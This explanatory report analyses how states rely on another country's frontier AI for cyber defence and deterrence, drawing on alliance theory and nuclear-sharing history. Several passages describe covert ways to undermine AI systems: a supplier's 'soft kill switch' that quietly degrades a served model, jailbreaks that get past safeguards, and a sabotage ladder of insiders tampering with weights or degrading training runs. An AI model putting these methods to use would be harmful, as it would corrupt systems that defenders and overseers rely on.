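# Relying on another state's frontier AI for security

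## What it means to rely on another state's AI for security

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, together with the software and safeguards around it. A few companies in the United States and China build these systems. Most other states cannot build them, and some have begun to use them for part of their security or to count on a partner that does. In such a relationship, the *patron* is the state whose government has legal power over the AI, and the *dependent state* is the one that relies on that AI.

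In June 2026, Australia's cyber defenders were using an AI tool that the US government could cut off by letter. Around the start of that month, the country's national security agencies and the defenders of its critical infrastructure gained access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. They lost it two weeks later because the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out all foreign nationals, Information Age reported in *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*. The US lifted the order within three weeks, but Australian agencies still did not have Mythos back at that point, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*.

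### How a model reaches a foreign user

A trained model is a file of numbers called *weights*. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program adjusts them repeatedly, using huge amounts of data, until the model's answers improve. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. *Compute* usually means those chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Training takes a great deal of compute before the model is useful, and every answer afterwards takes some more.

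Customers of the leading American models do not normally receive the weights. The developer keeps them and *serves* the model by running it in data centres, receiving requests over a network and sending back answers. A defender who wants Mythos to check the control software of a power grid has to send that software to machines that the supplier controls, and cannot run the model if the service stops. The supplier can also change the service without stopping it. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) describes a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows the answers, lowers their accuracy or replaces the best model with an older one. She cites no case of a supplier doing this to a government, but serving makes it possible, and the user might find it hard to prove.

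Lawyers have not settled what is exported when one state relies on another's AI for security. US export controls developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the exported item is the weights, the act of running them, or the capability itself when anyone can call a model from anywhere. The US government applied the controls to Anthropic before anyone had written a rule that settles this question.

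An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, so any state with the hardware can keep a copy, and nobody can recall it. Most Chinese developers release their best models this way, though those models trail the leading American ones by some months. A dependent state can hold one as a *fallback*, a weaker system under its own control in case it loses access to the patron's.

The developer of a served model adds *safeguards*, measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. Some are refusals trained into the model, and others are separate programs that monitor the traffic. A *jailbreak* is a trick that gets past them. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same core as Mythos, but its safeguards divert risky questions to less capable models. Governments that want the unrestricted abilities must therefore join a *trusted-access programme*, in which the supplier vets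 users and gives them abilities withheld from the public.

Safeguards have a drawback for a security agency. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. An agency that accepted such terms would give a foreign company a month's record of its questions, and therefore of the weak points that worry it.

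### Who builds frontier systems

At the end of November 2026, the leading public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the 18-point gap comes from a recent change in how the index is calculated.

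China is still a possible patron. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, including large firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The Chinese government, too, has legal power over its developers, because the country's National Intelligence Law compels companies to cooperate with the state's security services, as Gupta notes.

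The main barrier for everyone else is compute. 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times the AI computing power of China, which ranks second. Spending is similarly uneven. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies expect more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI. In July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI data centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The two sums are not directly comparable, since one is a single year's corporate spending on all kinds of equipment and the other is a public programme, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

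Some states train their own models. South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best from either country. A national model also does not end a state's dependence on its patron, because Washington can still influence such projects through the hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics and industry, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, and India's national AI programme has installed more than 38,000 AI chips, all foreign-made.

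It is unclear whether the number of frontier AI builders will shrink further. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), says that just a few countries produce frontier models, with many groups not far behind. If the next important thresholds require far more resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other nations could face "military irrelevancy" unless they came to some international agreement. If the thresholds require few resources, small groups could develop destabilising weapons. OpenAI sells access to large models and benefits if people believe that scale is decisive, but the paper leaves open which of these outcomes will occur.

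### Three forms of reliance

Public debate tends to conflate three arrangements that fail in different ways. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), for example, mentions the argument that countries might seek "protection" through close access to American or Chinese technology. But a state can have access to a tool without being protected by an ally, and vice versa.

In *direct use*, the dependent state runs the patron's models in its own defence, as in the Australian case. New Zealand does the same. Its National Cyber Security Centre confirmed in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026) that it "is accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers. (The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.) Direct use serves *deterrence by denial*, which means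 discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. It fails when the supplier or its government cuts the service, and can fail within hours.

Under *AI-equipped protection*, the patron defends the dependent state with armed forces that use AI, and the dependent state may never use a model itself. Gupta calls the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 the first in which a military has used frontier AI on such a scale. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks. An ally that relies on American forces now depends on those systems even if none of its officials has an account. The ally risks the forces not coming, or the AI they rely on performing badly. A company cutting off access is a smaller threat, because the patron can change suppliers. When the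 Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026 after a dispute over limits on military use, OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours.

The remaining arrangement, an *AI-backed threat*, is the most speculative of the three. The dependent state counts on potential attackers to believe that the patron would use its superior AI against them. This is a kind of *extended deterrence*, in which a patron tries to prevent an attack on another state, and it works mainly by *punishment*, the prospect of retaliation. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI compute could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and they do not claim to know. They also sketch how an advantage in planning might work. Some military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until one thinks enough steps ahead. A side whose AI plans past that depth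 can set traps that the other side cannot see. However, they also note that an adversary may be unable to observe advances made inside a small data centre. This is a problem for deterrence, because an attacker has to know of a capability to fear it.

### Five rights a partner might hold

A dependent state does not own the system, but it may have some say over it. The possible rights can be ranked by how much freedom the patron gives up.

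The most basic level is *access*, a claim to use the system at all. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI decided to let the European Commission use GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 named partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Most governments had neither model. Those that did have access had permission rather than a right, because nothing on the public record obliged the companies to continue providing it.

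*Notice* means a warning before withdrawal, long enough to move work to a fallback. A contract might require ninety days. Gupta observes that no international rule requires a company to give warning before it stops service, even in wartime. Anthropic had little chance to give any in June. The government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, without details of the security concern, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling the models for every customer.

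A right to *information* covers what the system can do, how it fails and when it changes. Britain comes closest to having this right. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, tested Mythos in simulated cyberattacks and published an evaluation in April 2026. The results apply only to the model as it was when tested, so a state worried that the model could be quietly degraded would need the right to repeat the evaluation.

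*Consultation* would let the dependent state make its case before the patron decides, but would not let it block the decision. If Australia had held this right in June, the United States would have had to hear its case before sending the letter, but could still have sent it.

The highest level is *consent*, a right to block. In arms deals, the supplier often holds this right. France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic-warfare suite of the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French authorisation for any substantial modification, including fitting its own weapons. If a dependent state instead held a consent right over an AI system, the patron could not withdraw or alter the system without that state's agreement.

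These rights apply to different decisions in each form of reliance. In direct use, they apply to whether the patron cuts or changes a service. In AI-equipped protection, they apply to how the patron's forces use AI on the ally's territory or on its behalf. With an AI-backed threat, they apply to whether the patron makes the threat and whether it carries it out. Access and notice matter little for such a threat because the dependent state never uses the system, but consultation and consent would matter a great deal.

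It also matters who grants the right, because a right that binds only the supplier gives no protection against the supplier's government. A company can promise notice in good faith and then receive an order that leaves it no time to give any. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive but obeyed it.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Some software flaws let an intruder in, and one that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a *zero-day vulnerability*. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an *exploit*, the code that makes use of it, while a defender has to find the flaw and install a fix. For decades, a shortage of skilled people slowed both. Anthropic claims that Mythos found thousands of significant vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) warns, in guidance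 published with Australia's cyber agency, that frontier models can also chain several minor flaws into one serious break-in.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six agencies from the five partner countries signed a joint warning, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They say AI is shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Most of their advice is familiar (repairing flaws faster, exposing fewer systems to the internet, replacing software that nobody maintains), but they also tell organisations to use AI in their own defence, because adversaries already use it. The warning appeals to business leaders and contains no measurements. It does not discuss who may use which model, although two of the six signatories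 were American officials and their government's ban on foreign access to Mythos, imposed ten days earlier, was still in force.

Events since then have mostly supported the warning. In October the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is responsible for the country's cyber defence, called AI the defining force in cyber threats over the past year. The Straits Times reported in *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* that the agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity, 80% more than the year before. That figure depends on how closely the agency watches for attacks as well as on how many there are. In the same weeks, governments and companies were hurrying to fix critical flaws that someone had found, using an OpenAI model, in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

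Not every state necessarily needs the strongest model. ASD advises that organisations can get strong results from widely available AI tools if they have good software to coordinate them. Australia's Department of Home Affairs went further in May, telling government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", as iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The country's security agencies were getting Mythos at about the same time, which is compatible with this advice. A state can manage prompt repairs and strict access controls by itself, and these help against an intruder no matter how the intruder found the flaw. A stronger model probably matters most in the search for unknown flaws in vital systems, where the side with the better tool may find them first.

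## What theories of deterrence and alliances predict

Whether a borrowed AI system deters attackers depends on what they expect to gain and lose. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) models the decision as a short game. A potential attacker chooses whether to attack a small state, and if it does, the state's protector chooses whether to fight or give way. The attacker cannot be sure what the protector will do, so it weights the value of each outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is. It attacks if the weighted average is better than peace.

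Suppose an attacker would gain B from an attack, the patron would inflict losses of C if it acted, and the attacker believes the patron would act with probability p. Peace is worth 0 to the attacker. An attack is worth B if the patron stays out and B − C if it acts, so its expected value is B − p × C. Deterrence by punishment therefore works when p × C exceeds B. If the gain is 10 and the losses are 50, the attacker is deterred when it thinks the patron is more than 20% likely to act. If the patron could inflict losses of 200, the probability would only need to be above 5%.

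A threat of terrible harm can deter an adversary even when almost nobody believes it will be carried out, but it does little to reassure the ally it is meant to protect. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the late 1960s, said that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans.

Deterrence by denial works when the attacker's chance of success multiplied by B is less than the cost of attacking. Suppose the gain B is again 10, an attack costs 2, and an attack on a poorly defended state succeeds 60% of the time. The attacker's expected gain is 6, which is more than the cost, so it attacks. If the patron's AI cuts the chance of success to 15%, the expected gain falls to 1.5, and the attacker stays away.

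AI also lowers the cost of attacking, which can undo this result. If that cost fell from 2 to 1, the same defence would still stop most attacks but would no longer deter the attacker. Deterrence also depends on the attacker expecting the defence to be there. Even at a cost of 2, if the attacker believes the state will have the patron's AI only 80% of the time, its expected chance of success is 24%, and attacking becomes worthwhile again. In this example, the attacker is deterred only if it thinks the AI is at least 89% likely to be available.

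### Making a promise to fight abroad believable

Attackers rarely doubt that a state will defend its own territory. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling remarks that nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The United States had the same weapons in both cases, so the difference was in how likely people thought it was to fight.

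Schelling's remedy is for the patron to give up options that might tempt it in an emergency. An army that visibly burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it has to fight. The Western garrison in Berlin worked in a similar way. Its troops, about 12,000 of them, could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Washington would have had to respond if they had died in an attack. The commitment held for West Berlin, which it clearly covered and which the Soviets never attacked. It was vague about the city as a whole, and when the Berlin Wall went up, the Western powers interpreted their obligations in a way that let them do nothing.

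Serving a model from home is close to the opposite of burning a bridge behind one's own troops, because the patron can withdraw by sending a letter. Access alone should therefore do little to convince an attacker that the patron would fight. A loosely worded promise would have the same weakness as the one that covered all of Berlin. If an agreement promises "access to advanced AI" without specifying the model or the capacity, an attacker can expect the patron to choose the interpretation that commits it to the least when under pressure.

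Governments can make a promise credible in two main ways, according to Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). They can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually because voters would punish them. Or they can *sink costs* by spending money now that they would not spend unless they cared. A public treaty guaranteeing AI service to an ally would tie hands, and paying for a data centre reserved for that ally would sink costs. Some measures do both. The Berlin garrison was expensive to keep, and losing it would have been politically unbearable.

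Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, ask whether nuclear states can protect their allies just by announcing a commitment, or must also station nuclear weapons on the allies' territory. In a summary for LSE (2014), they report that public commitments were more effective, and conclude that an American arsenal kept offshore would protect Europe as well as bombs based there. However, patrons may station weapons where they already expect trouble, which would make the weapons look less useful than they are. If the result holds for AI, a dependent state should care more about getting a public and specific promise than about where the servers are. It should also expect the patron to resist making one, since a leader who has publicly committed to defend an ally can end up in a war he does not want.

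### What past crises show

Huth and Russett (1984) tested these ideas on 54 crises in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. Protection tended to succeed where the protector had close economic and political ties with the target and where the local military balance favoured the protector. A formal alliance, the overall strategic balance and the possession of nuclear weapons had no consistent relationship with success.

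*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) found similar results in a larger set of 58 cases, using a probit model to estimate how each factor changed the probability that deterrence would work. Deterrence was more likely to work if the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. It also helped if the defender answered firmness with firmness and concessions with concessions. A record of either backing down or refusing to compromise in earlier confrontations with the same opponent made failure more likely.

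Signorino and Tarar reanalysed the data and disagreed with several of these findings. Ordinary probit treats each outcome as if one actor had produced it, although the attacker's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do. Their model includes that expectation. In it, nuclear weapons, arms transfers, trade and the long-term balance of forces all affect whether deterrence succeeds, and democratic defenders are more likely to fight for their partners. The model correctly predicts over 96% of the attackers' decisions, but this is less impressive because they fitted it to those same decisions.

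In theory, strengthening a defender does not always reduce the risk of war. War requires both an attack and a defence. An attacker may take what it wants without a war if the defender is sure to give way, and it will not attack if the defender is sure to fight. The risk of war can therefore peak between these cases, when the attacker wrongly expects the defender to give way. An AI guarantee that the attacker only partly believes could put a dependent state in that position.

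An odd result in these studies is that alliances seemed to make deterrence fail more often. Fearon offers an explanation in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), which uses the same 58 cases, and Signorino and Tarar also discuss it. An alliance deters less determined attackers, who never start a crisis and so never appear in the data. Those who challenge an allied state anyway are the most willing to fight. Crisis data like these therefore understate how much alliances help, and data on cyberattacks against well-protected countries would have the same flaw.

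The finding most relevant to AI is probably the one about quick victories. It suggests that a dependent state gains more from what the patron's AI does inside that state's own networks and forces than from the patron's overall lead. But the finding comes from crises between armies, going back to 1885, and an intruder in a computer network does not need a quick and decisive victory because he can try again the day after a failed attempt.

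### Whether AI can serve as the threat

An AI-backed threat has to affect both p and C, and it runs into trouble with each.

Showing a capability may destroy it. If the patron's AI has found an unknown flaw in a rival's air-defence network, a demonstration would show the rival which flaw to repair. If the patron keeps the flaw secret, the rival will not count it in C. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to know when revealing a clandestine capability has a stabilising effect and when a government should avoid it. Nuclear weapons do not have this problem, since watching a test does not enable a rival to protect its cities against them.

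If the patron's lead is short, a rival that expects to match the patron's present abilities within months may wait, or may doubt that the patron will still be ahead when the crisis comes. Deterrence also depends on attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. Suppose the patron would act 30% of the time if it knew the culprit, but can identify the culprit only half the time. The attacker's p falls to 15%, and in the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a cost of 50, the threat of punishment no longer deters. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI could make misattribution more common, in which case the patron might also punish the wrong state.

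Defenders of such threats have reasonable answers. The patron can prove its AI's general ability without revealing a particular secret, for instance through outside tests like Britain's evaluation of Mythos. A patron whose AI finds thousands of flaws loses little by revealing one. Even a short lead can last if the leader keeps improving its AI. The patron could also use AI only to identify the attacker, and retaliate with sanctions or air strikes.

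These answers make the threat plausible against a large, identifiable attack. They make it less plausible against the everyday intrusions that most worry cyber agencies, where the attacker gains little and the patron has little will to respond. Denial works better against these intrusions because it does not depend on a threat. Repairing a flaw stops an attacker from using it even if nobody has identified him, and whether or not the patron is willing to respond. The repair also stays in place if the patron later withdraws the model. However, it may not deter attackers, since those who do not know about it may still try.

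### Abandonment, entrapment and the price of protection

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Snyder describes two fears that allies have about each other: *abandonment*, when a partner fails to help in a crisis, and *entrapment*, when a partner drags its ally into a conflict that the ally does not want. A state that moves closer to its patron lowers the risk of abandonment but raises the risk of entrapment. The patron must also decide how firmly to commit, because firm support may embolden the ally and alarm the adversary.

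Schelling's account of Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast, shows how an ally can entrap its patron. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops there and could not easily have evacuated them. The United States had no great wish to take risks for Quemoy, but it could hardly let that army perish. A patron that serves AI from home can avoid this position because it can cut the service, or restrict it to defensive uses, if the ally behaves provocatively. Snyder's theory thus predicts that patrons will value the off switch because it lets them withdraw support, which is also why allies fear it.

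Rubin argues in a 2026 article on the duty of allies to defend one another that a state may break this duty if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it cannot reduce that likelihood. A dependent state whose patron took this view would have to expect the patron to withdraw its AI service during a confrontation, when the dependent state would need it most.

The dependent state can be entrapped too. Schelling points out that when the United States was ready to help India against China in 1962, its main aims were to restrain China and reassure other governments. He compares such a patron to a policeman, whose intervention may benefit the victim only incidentally, and adds that the victim might prefer not to be fought over. A state that hosts the patron's data centres, or lets the patron's forces run AI operations from its bases, could be fought over in the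 same way.

Surveys in South Korea show that citizens feel both fears. In a survey experiment on the American nuclear guarantee, reported in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020), Lauren Sukin found that a more credible guarantee could increase support for a South Korean bomb. She explains this by the fear that Washington might really use its weapons. In a doctoral dissertation, Leppo surveyed South Koreans about unreliable partners and found that unreliability reduced their trust in an alliance agreement and made them want less military integration. People may thus want their own weapons both when the patron seems too reluctant to fight and when it seems too willing. Neither survey was about AI, and respondents could favour a weapon without having to pay for it.

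Several governments are spending money to hedge against losing American protection. In an opinion piece, *The Allies Who Cannot Afford to Quit America*, Le-Thu (2026) writes that nearly every Asian government has become less certain of American commitments. Japan kept military spending below 1% of GDP for decades and now spends close to 2%. Yet even the long-range missiles that Japan now builds itself would rely on American targeting data.

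A state that relies on an ally for protection also usually gives up some autonomy, the freedom to pursue its own aims. James Morrow built a theory around this trade-off in 1991 and tested it on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. According to Miyaoka's summary in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, the strong state in an unequal alliance provides security, and the weak state offers military bases or some control over its policies in return. Such alliances tend to outlast those between equals, because equals have to renegotiate when one becomes weaker, whereas what the weak state offers in an unequal alliance does not depend on its strength.

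In return for access to AI, a client state might match the patron's export controls, keep a rival's equipment out of its telephone network, or accept the patron's terms on data. Morrow also expected a state whose military capabilities are growing to demand more autonomy from its partner. If the patron's lead in AI widens, the concessions it demands for access should therefore grow.

Miyaoka doubts part of the theory because it fits Japan badly. Over six decades Japan spent more on its forces and took on more tasks within the alliance, so under the theory it should have been able to reclaim some autonomy. But the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. He also notes that the bases benefit Japan, whose government regards the American troops there as a tripwire that would bring the United States into a war automatically. A state that relies on a patron's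 AI service may give up as much autonomy as it would for a base, without getting anything on its soil that the patron would have to defend.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how a patron can gain more from its clients than they agreed to give. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after 2001, and US pressure helped get Iranian banks expelled in 2012.

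A frontier AI service is a hub of this kind, since the developer's government can order it to hand over records or turn customers away. The theory predicts that the patron will do both when the stakes are high enough, whatever it intended when it offered the service. But a hub gives power only while the alternatives are poor. Each time the patron exploits its position, it gives customers a reason to pay for a weaker model of their own or download a Chinese one, so a patron that thinks ahead may hold back.

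### How available the patron's AI has to be

How well a state fares by relying on a patron's AI depends largely on the probability, q, that the AI is available when an attack comes. As an invented example, suppose that an attack causes losses of 100 if the state has no AI defence, 20 if it has the patron's AI, and 45 if it has only its own weaker system, which costs 5 to maintain.

A state that relies only on its patron's AI loses 20 if that AI works, which has probability q, and 100 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 100 − 80q. A state that uses only its own system loses 45 plus 5 for upkeep, or 50 regardless of q. A state with both loses 20 if the patron's AI works and 45 if it doesn't, plus 5 for upkeep, so its expected loss is 50 − 25q.

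| q | Patron only | Own system only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 0.70 | 44 | 50 | 32.5 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 50 | 26.25 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 50 | 25 |

Relying on the patron alone is better than relying on the state's own system when q is above 0.625. It is better than having both only when q is above about 0.91, because below that level the fallback saves more than its upkeep costs.

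The result depends on two generous assumptions, that an attack is certain and that the patron's AI is free. If the chance of an attack during the period the upkeep covers were one in ten, the fallback would be worth having only if q were below about 0.09. Treating an attack as certain suits a ministry that faces serious intrusions every year, while a state preparing for a single unlikely war might be nearer the one-in-ten case. If access to the patron's AI meant a loss of 10, in money or autonomy, having both systems would be better than having only the state's own system only when q was above 0.4.

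The most common mistake would be to estimate q from peacetime reliability. Suppose the service works 99% of the time in peacetime. With q at 0.99, the state should not pay for a fallback. But if the patron would withhold the service in three crises out of ten, the relevant q is about 0.7, and going without a fallback raises the expected cost of an attack from 32.5 to 44.

There are several reasons to expect a lower q in a crisis. The patron may need its computing power for its own forces. Le-Thu gives a parallel from the war with Iran, when the United States moved missile-defence interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East and allies began to fear that their weapons orders would arrive late. The patron may also fear entrapment. Finally, the attacker chooses when to strike, and if it can tell when the service is down, it will wait for such a day. An average q over all days is then nearly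 useless.

Instead, q could rise. A patron that sees its own reputation at stake could lift restrictions and send engineers. Schelling thought the United States had to stand firm in Berlin partly because the Soviets would otherwise have stopped believing its threats elsewhere, and the same reasoning might lead a patron to keep an AI service running for an ally under attack. That would be most likely in a public crisis with a clear aggressor, and least likely in a quiet campaign of intrusions that the patron could ignore without embarrassment.

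### The sabotage argument

A rival might also attack the patron's AI directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will not let any one of them pull far ahead in developing *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Other states would have reason to disable such a project because a rival that controlled superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

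The argument depends on sabotage being easier than protection. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that begins with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the weights or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

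Whether rivals would act is less clear. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that is behind has a strong reason to strike first only if AI brings a sudden and decisive advantage. If the benefits come gradually, the state loses by attacking and can live with not attacking. A rival also cannot threaten a project that it cannot see, such as one hidden in a small data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want deterrence to rest on common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage the other, but a victim that mistakes covert sabotage of a training run for bad luck does not learn that its rival is ready to do this.

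Even a weaker version of the argument, that rivals can hold back the patron's most ambitious projects, would mean that an ally should not base its security on the hope that the patron will one day be unbeatable. An attack on the patron's data centres could also cut off every state they serve at the same time, probably in the middle of a crisis. This would lower q for all of them, so they could not count on borrowing capacity from one another. Tampering would be worse in one respect, because the ally might go on trusting a model that no longer finds the flaws it should.

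Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would spare the population. A small, crowded ally may have no such site, and if it hosted the patron's machines to get better service, it would be putting a target for a rival's missiles near its own people. They also suggest inspections that would let rivals distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve customers. This would help a dependent state, which needs the service but not the race to superintelligence. But a large data centre can both serve a model and train the next one, and a rival that feared the training would have little reason to spare a data centre because it also served customers.

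## What control allies obtained over nuclear weapons they did not own

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for relying on a weapon that another state controls. Since 1943 the United States has promised allies a supply of nuclear weapons, a voice in discussions about them, or a veto over their use. Enough documents are now public to compare these promises with what the allies could have enforced.

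### Britain's lost veto

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on an atomic bomb. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), neither country could use the bomb against a third party, or tell anyone else about the project, without the other's consent.

The consent clause was used once, when American officials told their British counterparts that they had decided to bomb Japan and the British did not object. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, considers it debatable whether an objection would have changed the decision.

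The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act barred American officials from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Leading senators learned of the British veto in 1947 and wanted to end it. Britain gave it up in January 1948, less than five years after obtaining it, in exchange for limited technical cooperation. The veto rested on a promise between two leaders that did not bind Congress, and Britain could not enforce it.

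British ministers had already decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. Britain tested one in 1952 and moved on to hydrogen bombs in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the Act to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress by themselves, a condition only Britain met. The two governments then signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force. Britain thus regained access only after showing that it could build the weapons alone. It was still the lesser party. *UK-French Nuclear Cooperation in a New Nuclear Age* (Kippen, 2025) quotes the American defence secretary Robert McNamara's remark that London had accepted the status of "junior partner" in exchange for a special relationship.

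In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because the tests were going badly and the costs were rising. The decision had little to do with Britain. The United States had other missiles and could do without Skybolt, but Britain had staked the future of its bomber force on it and got only a few weeks' warning.

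Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and secured a better arrangement. The United States would sell Britain Polaris missiles, which submarines fire from under water, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads. Britain assigned the force to NATO but kept the freedom to use it alone if its supreme national interests were at stake. Macmillan had no contractual right to Polaris, but it helped that Kennedy was friendly and did not want to bring down an allied government, and that Britain already made its own warheads and let American submarines use a Scottish harbour.

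Britain still buys its missiles, now Trident, from the United States, and draws them from a pool it shares with the US Navy. The prime minister can order their use without American permission, but Britain would struggle to keep them working for many years without American help. No other ally has obtained this much independence while relying on American nuclear technology.

### American bombs on allied soil

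The United States brought its first battlefield nuclear weapons to Europe in 1954. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States still keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In a policy summary from May 2026, NATO describes American control and custody of these bombs as "absolute". In a war, however, the United States could release some of them to allied air forces, whose pilots train to drop them from their own aircraft.

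This arrangement, known as *nuclear sharing*, dates from 1957. Mattelaer (2021), in *Nuclear Sharing and NATO as a ‘Nuclear Alliance’*, gives three reasons for it. Sharing made other allies less tempted to build their own bombs after Britain had done so and France had begun to. It also tied the allies' security together and gave NATO a nuclear option short of an all-out strike.

Some weapons gave both sides a physical means of stopping a launch. American Jupiter missiles stood in Italy from 1960 to 1963 under a *dual-key* system, in which an Italian and an American each had to turn a key to launch a missile. A looser version of this system applies to bombs carried by aircraft, where the United States holds the bomb and the ally holds the plane.

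In 1962 Kennedy ordered *permissive action links* installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are built-in locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without a code. Members of Congress had visited European bases in 1960 and been alarmed to find allied aircraft on alert, carrying American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. The locks solved that problem because an ally cannot use the bomb without the American code, but the Americans do not need a code from the ally.

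Several allies asked for a written right of consent, and some got one. Italy bargained hard, and in January 1962 the United States agreed to use nuclear weapons kept in Italy only with the Italian government's agreement. But only the Jupiter missiles had an Italian key, so Italy had to trust the Americans to ask before using any other weapon kept there.

Canada's case shows how exceptions can greatly weaken an ally's right to approve the use of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians that there would be an American finger on the trigger but a Canadian one on the safety catch. As prime minister he obtained a clause requiring both governments to authorise use. Canada's military had objected because the weapons were meant to shoot down Soviet bombers and would be useless if approval came late. Two years later the governments agreed on a list of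 emergencies in which the commander of North America's air defences could act without Canadian approval. The list included a Soviet attack on North America or on another NATO member, which covers most situations in which either government would have wanted to use the weapons.

British ministers considered asking for a physical key in 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive in Britain. Under an existing understanding, the president and the prime minister would speak to each other in person and decide jointly before American nuclear weapons were fired from British bases. Ministers decided against a key because asking for one would imply that they no longer trusted Washington. The launch procedure gave them some reassurance. Crews were supposed to drive the missiles off the base before firing, and according to an American Senate report this required the host country's help,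 which gave it an informal veto.

### Fifteen fingers on the safety catch

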